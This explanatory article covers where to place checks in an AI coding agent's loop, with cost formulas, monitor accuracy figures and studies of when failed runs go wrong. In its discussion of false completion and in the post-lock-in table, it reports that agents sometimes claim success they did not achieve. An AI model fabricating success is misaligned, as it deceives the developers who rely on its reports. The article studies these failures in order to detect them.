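# Catching AI coding-agent failures early: where checks are cheapest in the loop

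## How a coding agent's loop works and where a check can sit

An AI coding agent is a program that carries out programming tasks with little or no human help. A developer types a request in plain language, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. The agent then searches the project's files, edits code, runs commands and reports what it did. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples.

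Every coding agent has two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and generates more text in short pieces called tokens. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness or framework, is ordinary software around the model. It supplies the tools, carries out the actions in the model's output and controls when the agent stops.

Agents often fail, and failed attempts cost money. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. All 19 agents failed on the same 55 bugs, and those attempts used 12.4% of all the computing in the study. Where a developer can check for failures sooner depends on how the agent works.

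### One bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a small worked example in which a developer asks the agent to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains source code, and its tests are in auth.test.ts.

The scaffold assembles the context, which is the text the model will read. It contains general instructions, tool descriptions and the developer's request. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Here it requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output (three failures) to the context and sends the whole context back to the model.

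The model next issues tool calls to read auth.ts and auth.test.ts, and the scaffold adds their contents to the context. The model then issues calls to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, and this time all three pass. Finally, the model writes a message with no tool call: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The scaffold treats the lack of a tool call as the end of the job and returns control to the developer.

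Codex's loop also repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message for the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). That message may be an answer, a report of finished work or a further question. The stopping rule does not compare the message with the state of the code.

One turn of this loop, with its reasoning, action and result, is a step. A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the stop, and its record is a trajectory. Step counts from different sources may not be comparable. Anthropic counts four turns in the auth.ts run because it puts the edit and the second test command into a single turn. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) counts every thought, action and result separately, which can triple the number for the same run.

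A strong model's success on a task depends less on the scaffold than one might expect. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several scaffolds on 100 tasks with GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Qwen3.8 models. A bare scaffold with no general instructions, only a command line and a tool for submitting the answer, solved about as many tasks as Claude Code or Codex, which easily cost twice as much to run. In older models, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the gap in success rate between two scaffolds fell from 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. Scaffolds still matter for catching failures early because most checks are in the scaffold, where a developer can add a check without changing the model.

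The agent could see and edit the three tests in the auth.ts example. Researchers therefore score agents with hidden tests. In SWE-bench, some of these tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, while others already pass and must keep passing.

A fix can pass the agent's own tests but fail the hidden ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 bugs that needed only a small change to one file and that none of the 19 agents fixed. This happened to the best agents on these bugs, even though they found the right file every time. In one case, the plotting library matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it. The agent edited four files that handle display, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. Developers don't have hidden tests for real bugs, so these tests are mainly useful for measuring how good the other checks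 are.

### Six places for a check

A check is anything that inspects the agent's plan, action, code or claim and can block, warn, stop or send work back. Fixed code, a model or a person can perform it. Claude Code offers hooks for running checks, which can be scripts, model prompts or helper agents that the scaffold runs at set moments. A check could sit in six places in the auth.ts run.

1. Before the run, a person can check the instruction. "Fix the failing tests" leaves open whether the agent may change the tests themselves, and the developer can settle that with one more sentence. Claude Code also lets a script inspect the request at this point and reject it.

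2. Before an action executes, fixed code can inspect the command. Anthropic gives the example of a script that looks for `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole directories without asking for confirmation. If the script finds it, the scaffold blocks the command, passes the reason to the model and lets the run continue. An ordinary `npm test` goes through untouched. There is a catch in the default settings: if the script crashes or the developer mistyped its location, Claude Code usually lets the command proceed.

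3. Just after an action, fixed code can inspect the result. A common choice is a linter, a program that finds mistakes in code without running it, which the scaffold can start after every edit to auth.ts. The edit has already happened, so the linter can only send a warning back.

4. At intervals during the run, a model can read the latest steps and estimate whether the run is failing. Such a check is a monitor. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built one from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the 27-billion-parameter agent model whose runs they trained it on. It reads the task description and the last eight steps, and it can stop the run. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, so the auth.ts run would be over before it began.

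5. When the agent says it is finished, a model can compare the claim with a condition that the developer set in advance. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command, `/goal`, that does this: each time the agent tries to stop, a separate evaluator model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if the condition does not hold. For auth.ts, a script that ran `npm test` once more would do the same job.

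6. After the run, fixed code can run the whole project's automated tests, and a person can review the change before it joins the main code. Live use comes last, when customers who cannot log in report what everyone else missed.

A check only helps if something useful happens with its result. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs on a one-line bug in the web framework Django that used the same scaffold and nearly the same number of actions. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, made one edit, tested it several times and solved the task. The much older GPT-4 edited the code repeatedly and produced 28 syntax errors. The results of its edits, the third place on the list, reported those errors, but the run still failed.

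### Why long runs are expensive

AI companies charge by the token, and the scaffold resends the whole history at each step because the model keeps no memory between steps.

Suppose that each step adds s tokens to the context. The model reads s tokens at the first step, 2s at the second and ns at the nth. Over n steps the total is

s + 2s + … + ns = s·n(n+1)/2.

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses the same sum to estimate token use from its logs. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 465,000 over thirty, so three times as many steps means about eight and a half times as much reading.

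The formula is a simplification because it treats all steps as the same size, though reading a large file adds far more text than listing a directory. It also leaves out the initial text, which in Claude Code includes nearly 13,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, according to Park and colleagues. Finally, it ignores compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older history with a summary when the context approaches the model's limit. Compaction reduces the number of tokens the model processes in later steps, but Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

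Thirty steps is not a long run. Mehtiyev and Assunção found averages of about 40 to 44 steps on SWE-bench tasks that some agents solved and others failed. Park and colleagues found averages of 84 and 87 steps in two public collections of real Claude Code and Codex sessions, though a session can contain several tasks.

Caching makes the re-reading much cheaper. The provider stores its processing of text the model has already read and charges less when the same text is sent again. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) put the price of a cached token at 2.5% to 10% of the price of a fresh one. For Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues paid $4.40 per million fresh input tokens, $0.22 per million cached ones and $22 per million output tokens.

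The effect on the example is easy to work out. In a ten-step run, 10s of the 55s tokens are fresh and 45s are repeats. At a tenth of the price for repeats, the run costs as much as 14.5s fresh tokens. The thirty-step run has 30s fresh tokens and 435s repeats, which comes to 73.5s. Tripling the length now multiplies the cost of reading by about five instead of eight and a half. (This leaves out the output, and the surcharge that some providers add for storing text in the cache.)

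Bolin writes that with caching, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. But the customer still pays a little for every cached token at every step. Yang and colleagues cite a collection of 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions in which cached re-reads made up 95.6% of input tokens and about 59% of the actual bills. In the longest sessions that Park and colleagues examined, the share of the bill reached 73%.

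Later steps therefore cost more. Stopping a thirty-step run at step 15 avoids half the steps but 74% of the reading. If repeated text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, stopping there avoids about 65% of the reading cost.

Caching also affects how a check should intervene. The discount applies only to the part of the context before the first change, so adding a warning at the end preserves it, while changing earlier text forces the provider to reprocess everything after the change. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a scaffold deletes 1,000 old tokens that are followed by 5,000 newer ones. If cached tokens are a tenth of the full price, the deletion pays for itself only after 45 more requests.

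### How to measure a check

A check that looks for failing runs can miss a bad run or flag a good one. The table applies Wang and colleagues' results to 100 runs, rounded to whole numbers. The agent used the model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers set their monitor to flag about one good run in ten.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run would fail | 15 | 18 | 33 |
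| Run would succeed | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The check catches 15 of the 33 failing runs, so its detection rate, or recall, is 45%. It wrongly flags 7 of the 67 good runs, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of its 22 alarms, 15 are right, which gives a precision of 68%.

Precision depends on how often the agent fails as well as on the check. If a better agent failed in only 10 runs out of 100, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch four or five failing runs and flag about nine good ones. Only about a third of its alarms would be right. A check that works well on one model can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a more reliable successor.

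Most monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more good runs. When Wang and colleagues allowed false alarms on 25% of good runs, the detection rate rose to 68%.

AUC summarizes the score across all possible alarm levels as the chance that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 33 × 67 = 2,211 such pairs. If "alarm" and "no alarm" were the only scores, the monitor would rank 900 pairs correctly and 126 incorrectly, and tie on 1,185. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives an AUC of 0.675. The monitor's full scores contain more information than a yes or no, so their AUC could differ.

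None of these measures accounts for how early an alarm comes. Wang and colleagues compared their monitor with a simple rule based only on the number of steps. On the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, both caught 34.7% of the failing runs, with false alarms on about 5% of good runs. The monitor raised its alarms earlier, so it saved 15.7% of all tokens, compared with 10.9% for the step-count rule.

### Three failures to catch

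False completion means the agent reports that the task is done when it is not. Tool misuse means the agent makes a tool call that is malformed or mistaken, or one that works as called but does harm or exceeds what the developer allowed. Drift means the agent departs during the run from the task or constraints the user stated.

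## What makes a check cheap or expensive

Checks for these failures can take up money and time in four ways, and a check that takes little in one way can take a lot in another. Performing the check adds computing charges, waiting time or working hours to every run, good or bad. False alarms interrupt work that was fine. Misses let faults through to do damage later. When a check does catch a fault, somebody still has to repair it, and the amount of work depends on how much the agent has built on the mistake by then.

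### The four costs in one example

The Chinese technology company Tencent scans every change to its advertising software with a static analyser, which looks for bugs without running the code. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 433 of its alarms from September 2024 to June 2025 and found that 328 were false. They had excluded other alarms, mostly because the records were incomplete. With those included, more than 90% were false. Analysers of this kind are designed to tolerate false alarms, because companies would rather read them than miss a bug.

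The scan is automatic, but people have to review its alarms. A developer spends about ten minutes on each alarm, and a second reviewer spends another ten on each alarm the developer dismisses. For every real bug in the sample, Tencent's staff therefore spent about an hour on false alarms.

The researchers then tried sorting the alarms with language models. Their most accurate method combined a model with further static analysis. With Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, it took 17 seconds and $0.12 per alarm, dismissed 94% of the false alarms and kept 88% of the real bugs. For all 433 alarms, that is about $52 to save the staff some 100 hours, provided nobody rereads what the model dismissed. But the method would also dismiss about 13 real bugs. If each takes over eight hours longer to deal with later, the staff save no time overall. Du and colleagues suggest that the method could replace at least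 one of the two human rounds. Keeping the other would give a person a chance to find some of the 13 bugs.

The price of a model call did not reliably predict its quality. With a plain prompt, Qwen-3-Coder cost $0.0013 per alarm, about 1/90 as much as the Claude method, but it missed nearly half of the false alarms and dismissed 38% of the real bugs. DeepSeek-R1 with the combined method cost $0.0025 and did almost as well as Claude, although it took 58 seconds.

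### Adding up the costs

For a single check, the added expected cost per run is

c + p·d·R + (1−p)·f·F + p·(1−d)·L.

- c is the price of performing the check.
- p·d·R is the average repair bill. Here p is the share of runs that are faulty, d is the detection rate, and R is the cost of a repair at the point where the check catches the fault.
- (1−p)·f·F is the average cost of false alarms. The share of good runs is 1−p, f is the false-alarm rate, and F is the cost of one false alarm.
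- p·(1−d)·L is the average cost of misses, where L is the loss if a fault escapes.

Without the check, every faulty run leads to the loss L, which averages p·L per run. The check is worth having if its expected cost is lower than that. Rearranged, the condition is

p·d·(L − R) > c + (1−p)·f·F.

The left side is what is saved by catching faults at this stage instead of letting them through, and the right side is the cost of running the check plus the cost of its false alarms.

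In this invented example, a check costs $1, catches 60% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. A repair costs $10, a false alarm $5 and an escaped fault $100. The table shows the average cost per run for an agent that fails often and for one that rarely fails.

| | 20% of runs faulty | 2% of runs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the check | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Repairs | $1.20 | $0.12 |
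| False alarms | $0.40 | $0.49 |
| Misses | $8.00 | $0.80 |
| Total with the check | $10.60 | $2.41 |
| Total without it | $20.00 | $2.00 |

The same check nearly halves the cost of the worse agent and adds to the cost of the better one. It breaks even when about 2.8% of runs are faulty. A developer who switches to a stronger model should therefore recalculate which checks are worth keeping.

Missed failures account for most of the cost in the first column. Making the check free would save $1 per run, while raising its detection rate from 60% to 70% would save $1.80.

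F depends on what happens after an alarm. If the scaffold only adds a warning to the context, F is the few extra tokens the agent reads before carrying on. If the alarm stops the run, F can be the whole value of a run that would have succeeded.

The loss L from a bug that a check misses depends on the later checks. If a linter misses a bug, a test may catch it a minute later, but a bug that the last reviewer misses reaches customers. Adding a good late check therefore reduces the value of the earlier ones.

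OpenAI uses a similar calculation for individual comments from its automated code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) multiplies the chance that a comment is right by the cost it would save. From this it subtracts the cost of having a person verify the comment, as well as the cost of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the comment is wrong. The calculation leaves out bugs the reviewer never mentions, so it favours precision over recall.

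They prioritize precision because developers bypass a noisy check, which then catches nothing. They accept an oversensitive checker during model training, where no developer has to read the alarms. Precision also matters less for a command that could delete a customer's data, because L is then far larger than F.

### Which check to run first

Most projects have several checks, and when one rejects a change, the rest can become unnecessary. If a linter rejects the agent's change, there is no point running an hour of tests on it. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* (Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar) describes the same situation in a factory. An item must pass every test at the final inspection, each test has its own cost, and the inspection ends at the first failure. The order of the tests doesn't affect which items pass, but it changes the average cost of inspection.

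The total cost of checking is lowest when checks run in increasing order of cost divided by probability of rejection. If check A costs 1 unit and rejects 10% of changes, while check B costs 20 units and rejects 50%, their ratios are 10 and 40, so A should go first.

- With A first, every change pays 1 and the 90% that pass also pay 20. The average is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.
- With B first, every change pays 20 and the 50% that pass also pay 1. The average is 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 20.5.

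If we replace A with check C, which also costs 1 but rejects only 1% of changes, C's ratio is 100. Running C first costs 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8 on average, while running B first still costs 20.5. C should still go second, even though it costs a twentieth as much as B, because it so rarely makes running B unnecessary.

Running checks in increasing order of cost divided by rejection probability gives the lowest expected total cost. If two neighbouring checks have costs c₁ and c₂ and rejection probabilities q₁ and q₂, running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ on average, and running check 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. Running check 1 first is cheaper exactly when c₁/q₁ is less than c₂/q₂. Swapping the two doesn't change the expected cost of the checks before or after them, so a developer can keep swapping out-of-order neighbours until the whole list is sorted by this ratio.

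The problem dates from the late 1950s. *Sequential testing problem*, a review of the field by Ünlüyurt (2025), takes the rule from a 1972 paper by Butterworth on testing for faults. Databases use the same rule to decide which condition of a search to test first. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) writes it as (s − 1)/c, where s is the share of records that pass a condition and c is the cost of testing it. Sorting from the lowest value to the highest gives the same order as before.

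The rule assumes that the results are independent, meaning that passing one check does not change the chance of passing another, but checks on code often overlap. Suppose a project adds a second linter, D, to checks A and B. D costs 3 and rejects 10% of changes, so its ratio is 30 and the rule gives the order A, D, B. If D's results are independent of the others, that order costs 19.9 on average, compared with 20.35 for A, B, D. But if D rejects exactly the same changes as A, it never rejects anything that A has passed. A, D, B then costs 21.7, while A, B, D still costs 20.35. Dropping D would reduce the cost to 19.

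Ünlüyurt says that finding the best order is NP-complete when the results of the checks depend on each other, so no known method is fast for every large case. This hardly matters for a project with six checks, because a computer can try all 720 orders, but finding out how much the checks overlap is hard.

Two other simplifications matter more for coding agents. The first is that the rule treats every rejection as correct. In the cost formula, the probability of rejection is p·d + (1−p)·f, so false alarms raise a check's rank just as real catches do. A check that rejected half of all changes at random would rank as high as B if it cost the same. Ünlüyurt notes that with imperfect tests, the calculation needs either a cost for wrong verdicts or a limit on how often they occur.

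The rule also assumes that any check can go first, but nobody can test code before the agent has written it. The rule works for ordering the linter, the tests and the review of a finished change, but not for choosing between a check at step 5 and one at the end, because the work needed to fix a failure and the harm from missing it may differ between those points.

### Fixed code, models and people

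Checks differ enormously in price. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured some of the lowest prices in *StopLoss*. They trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to read an agent's last three steps and estimate whether the run would fail, and compared these with large general-purpose models reading the same steps. At the expensive end is Anthropic's *Code Review*, which uses several agents to examine a pull request, a proposed change awaiting approval to join the main code.

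| Check | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as a step limit | Counted as zero by Liang and colleagues | Practically none |
| Five small trained models, last three steps | $0.00024 | About 1 second of GPU time |
| One large model, last three steps | $0.0018 to $0.077 | – |
| Model sorting one alarm at Tencent | $0.0011 to $0.12 | 2 to 110 seconds |
| Anthropic's review of one pull request | $15 to $25 on average | About 20 minutes |
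| Person inspecting one alarm at Tencent | Wages | 10 to 20 minutes |

These checks do different jobs, and the figure for the small models excludes the cost of training and idle hardware. A model is not always cheaper than a person. If a developer costs $60 an hour, Anthropic's review costs as much as 15 to 25 minutes of the developer's time. A team that runs the review after every update to a pull request pays for it each time.

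The review may be worth paying for if it raises few false alarms. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the review's findings as incorrect. The company counted these itself, and engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it. Even so, the figure is far below the false-alarm rate of Tencent's analyser, which was at least 75%.

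Whether a check is expensive also depends on the price of the run it checks. Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive model, for 425 runs on SWE-bench Verified, which cost $28.44 in total, or less than seven cents each. Checking those runs with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves, while checks by the five small models cost $0.44.

A better judge can therefore be worse value for money. On the same benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor of failure in the study, with an AUC of 0.75. Stopping the runs it flagged avoided 16% of the spending on the agent, but the checks cost 45% of that spending. On part of SWE-bench Pro, where the runs were more expensive, the same judge saved money. Liang and colleagues' break-even condition for stopping runs includes the price of the checks and the successes lost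 to false alarms.

Giving a model fewer tokens to check code may not make it miss many more bugs. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex only a small fraction of the tokens used to write a change, and it still found a large share of the serious bugs that the authors had confirmed. Additional tokens mostly reduced false alarms. But the test included only known bugs, and limiting tokens hurt detection more on code written by a model than on code written by a person.

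Fixed rules take little compute to run, but each one can find only what its programmer described. A script can block `rm -rf` every time, but it can't check whether the agent fixed the right bug. Static analysers also have to simplify how a program behaves, so they warn about sequences of events that can never occur.

The evidence for a step limit is mixed. In Liang and colleagues' runs, the number of steps predicted failure with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues' step-count rule did much better, matching their monitor's detection rate on Qwen3.5-9B. The results differ partly because Liang and colleagues compared runs only at points of similar spending, which removes most of the differences in length. They also found that failed runs tended to be longer.

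Models can judge things that are hard to state as a rule, such as whether a warning describes something that could really happen. In the Tencent study, they still struggled with long code and chains of interdependent conditions. They did much better when given the results of further static analysis; GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50% with a plain prompt to 93%.

Fixed code usually gives the same answer to the same input, with exceptions such as tests that depend on timing or a network. Model answers vary, so Du and colleagues asked the model each question three times and took the majority answer.

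Human reviewers' judgments also vary. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) judge proposed changes to three open-source projects. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. Inconsistency may not explain the whole gap, because standards may have changed since the original decisions. The maintainers could also reject a change for poor code quality, which SWE-bench's automated tests do not measure.

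Human review is the hardest of the three to expand, and agents seem to increase the amount needed for each change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Model reviewers still leave some work for people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with 2,590 respondents, 89% said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid.

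*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI increased the number of pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review. The company kept up mainly by bypassing human reviewers, and later in the study it approved some changes automatically.

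## When a failed run goes wrong and when the failure shows

An early check saves a lot only if the mistake happens early and leaves a sign the check can detect. There is good evidence that mistakes happen early, but detecting them early is much harder.

Zhao, Li and colleagues examined 1,794 runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026), of which 1,184 failed. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs in which automated tests score only the final state of the computer. Seven models attempted the same 89 tasks in three scaffolds. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Devstral 2, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Kimi K2 Instruct. The runs date from May 2025 onward, and newer models have since superseded all seven. Success rates ranged from 19% to 45%.

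Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for where and why each run failed. Two people then read each failed run in full, checked the draft labels against it and decided the final labels.

### One silent failure, step by step

In one of the runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose changes the program Git records.

1. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes the current folder. The move failed without an error message, and the agent carried on as if it had worked.
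2. At step 6, it ran two more Git commands, which also printed nothing. It was now committed to the wrong folder and never went back to check.
3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site in that folder. No errors appeared.
4. At step 23, it tried to register the new files with Git, which replied that the folder was not a Git repository.

Zhao and colleagues mark three moments in a failed run. The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined that the run would fail. In this run, it was the `cd` at step 2. Lock-in is the step after which they observed no correct recovery, here step 6. The first visible sign of failure came at step 23.

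Lock-in describes only what the agent did, so a locked-in run may still be recoverable. For example, a person who checked the run at step 23 could have moved the finished pages into the repository.

Asking for the name of the current folder after step 2 would have exposed the mistake with almost no extra work. If every step adds the same amount of text, the model had by then done about 1% of the reading it would do by step 23, and 92% of that total came after lock-in. But a developer would have had to think of this check in advance, and many other commands can fail silently.

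### Typical timing

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the mean was 42 because some runs were very long. The table gives the median step for each moment and applies the token-growth formula to a 27-step run. By step k of an n-step run, the model has processed k(k+1)/(n(n+1)) of the total input tokens. The last column assumes that repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price.

| Moment | Median step | Reading done | Reading cost with caching |
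|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 | 7% | 15% |
| Lock-in | About 12 | 21% | 30% |
| First visible sign | About 16 | 36% | 45% |
| End of run | 27 | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because the medians come from different distributions. A run with its decisive error at step 7 doesn't necessarily last 27 steps, and the median for the first visible sign excludes failed runs that had no visible sign.

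Even so, judging by the table, waiting for a visible sign keeps most of the saving. Stopping at step 7 would avoid 93% of the reading (85% with caching), and stopping at step 16 would still avoid 64% (55% with caching). Rescuing the run is harder, because by step 16 the typical run has already locked in.

### Why the recovery window is only one step

The recovery window is the number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in. Its median is one step, although the table's median steps for the decisive error and lock-in are five apart. Both figures can be right because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. Five invented runs show how this happens.

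| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

The real windows between the decisive error and lock-in also vary widely. In 39% of failed runs, both came at the same step. Lock-in came one or two steps later in 17% of failed runs and three or more steps later in 44%. In 239 runs, about a fifth of the total, the window lasted more than ten steps.

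In about 61% of failed runs, a check after every action therefore leaves at least one step to intervene before lock-in, provided it recognises the error at once. A check only every ten steps would usually come after lock-in.

### What causes the decisive error

In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, which Zhao and colleagues call an epistemic error. The largest group, 30.7% of all failed runs, began when the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified (a false premise). Another 14.9% began when the agent neglected a requirement in the instructions.

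A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8% of failures, and outside obstacles such as a broken environment accounted for most of the remaining 9.4%. Epistemic errors were the largest category for every combination of model and scaffold, ranging from 44% of failures for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2.

One false premise arose when Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. Its first command used `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and failed with the error "sudo: not found". The agent concluded that it lacked permission, when in fact the `sudo` program was missing.

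The agent's second command gave evidence against this. It tried to create the folder without `sudo` and then, only if that succeeded, to create a user group with `sudo`. The second half returned the same message as before, so the first half must have worked. The agent still built the folder in its home directory. At the end it checked the access rules there and found them correct, but the folder was in the wrong place.

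To catch this mistake, a check has to compare the result with the location in the instructions. A linter would miss it because every command was valid, and repeating the agent's own final test would miss it because that test checked the wrong folder.

### What agents do after an error

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. A check that stopped a run at the first error message would therefore stop most successful runs too.

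Successful and failed runs differed more in what the agent did next. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Some of this gap may come from how responses were counted. A successful run has no lock-in, so a response at any step counts, while in a failed run only responses before lock-in count.

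Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts lasted a median of 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the number of steps an agent spends on a repair but did not test a cap. A five-step limit would cut off up to half of the successful recoveries, so it would make more sense as a prompt to reconsider the diagnosis than as a reason to stop.

After lock-in, most agents carried on for some time. The table shows the main activity in the remaining steps.

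| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Fabricates success | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Runs in which the agent repairs the wrong problem or repeats the same approach account for 39% of failed runs but 68% of wasted steps. A check that detected only these two patterns could prevent much of this waste, even if it detected them well after lock-in.

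*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported such loops in runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered 150 SWE-bench Verified bugs that at least one of three tools had failed to fix. A tool with a fixed sequence of stages tended to fail early, usually by looking in the wrong part of the code, while agents more often got stuck in loops during the later repair stage. This fits with decisive errors happening early, because an agent that starts with a wrong diagnosis can spend most of its steps on repairs based on it. Liu and colleagues found that the most common cause was flawed reasoning, which kept the agent on a bad plan.

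They then added a second agent to review and correct the first one's strategy. The pair fixed 24 of 108 bugs that the original agent had failed to fix. A second attempt can succeed by luck, so some of the 24 fixes may not be due to the reviewer.

### Detecting lock-in while the run is in progress

People who label a finished run know how it ended. To see what a monitor could detect without that knowledge, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening of a run and asked whether the run had already locked in. They used 2,659 openings from 600 runs, half of which had failed.

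The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught just 18.2% of the locked-in runs when it knew only the name of the task, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. The median warning time was zero, so a typical correct alarm came no earlier than lock-in. The model flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

The requirements helped the model detect some causes of failure much more than others. Detection of neglected requirements rose from 3% to 22%, and detection of false premises from 15% to 32%. Detection of environment errors, which tend to produce obvious trouble in the output, rose only from 38% to 42%. The false-alarm rate on the openings of successful runs stayed at 2% to 3%, so the model was not just flagging tasks that looked hard.

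Adding the requirements to a monitor's instructions takes little work, since the developer has usually written them already. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the task specification limits detection, but it cannot be the only limit, because the monitor still missed 71% of locked-in cases when it had the requirements. A general model with a prompt may also be a weak monitor. Wang and colleagues' small trained model caught 45% of failing runs, though it predicted the final result instead of lock-in.

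The agent's own reasoning may also provide warnings. Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, looked for places where an agent states a conflict and proceeds without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct a network in which a node called U had no incoming links. Its software returned two links into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the task, but it reversed the two links and carried on without looking into the cause, and the run failed.

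Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 44 complete runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2 and flagged 16 for this pattern. Fifteen of the flagged runs failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. But in the flagged runs that failed, the pattern first appeared a median of 84% of the way through, by which point a model has done roughly 70% of its reading. In 43 runs by Gemma4-31B, the median was 83%, and the difference in failure rates between flagged and unflagged runs was too small to rule out chance. Sonnet could also see how each run ended, which a live monitor cannot.

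### What labels made in hindsight can show

Labels on finished runs can show the order of events and how many steps followed each one, but not that an error caused the failure, because nobody sees what would have happened without the error.

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) cites earlier work that defines the decisive error more strictly, as the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success. Language models found fewer than 15% of such steps. Applying the definition properly requires changing the step and rerunning the agent.

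Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rebuilt the state of the computer at many points in each failed run on SWE-bench Verified, restarted the agent from each point and counted how often it succeeded. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is V(t−1) − V(t), and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. The method took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, so it is useful for research but impractical as a check.

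On one matplotlib bug, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before step 6, a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code. It succeeded in 0 of 32 restarts from just after that search. The search was a harmless action and produced no error message, so a check on commands or results would not have flagged it.

Across 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through. Zhao and colleagues found similar timing by reading runs (step 7 of 27, or 26%), though the models, tasks and methods were different. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit, so a linter that runs after edits would usually run too late to prevent it.

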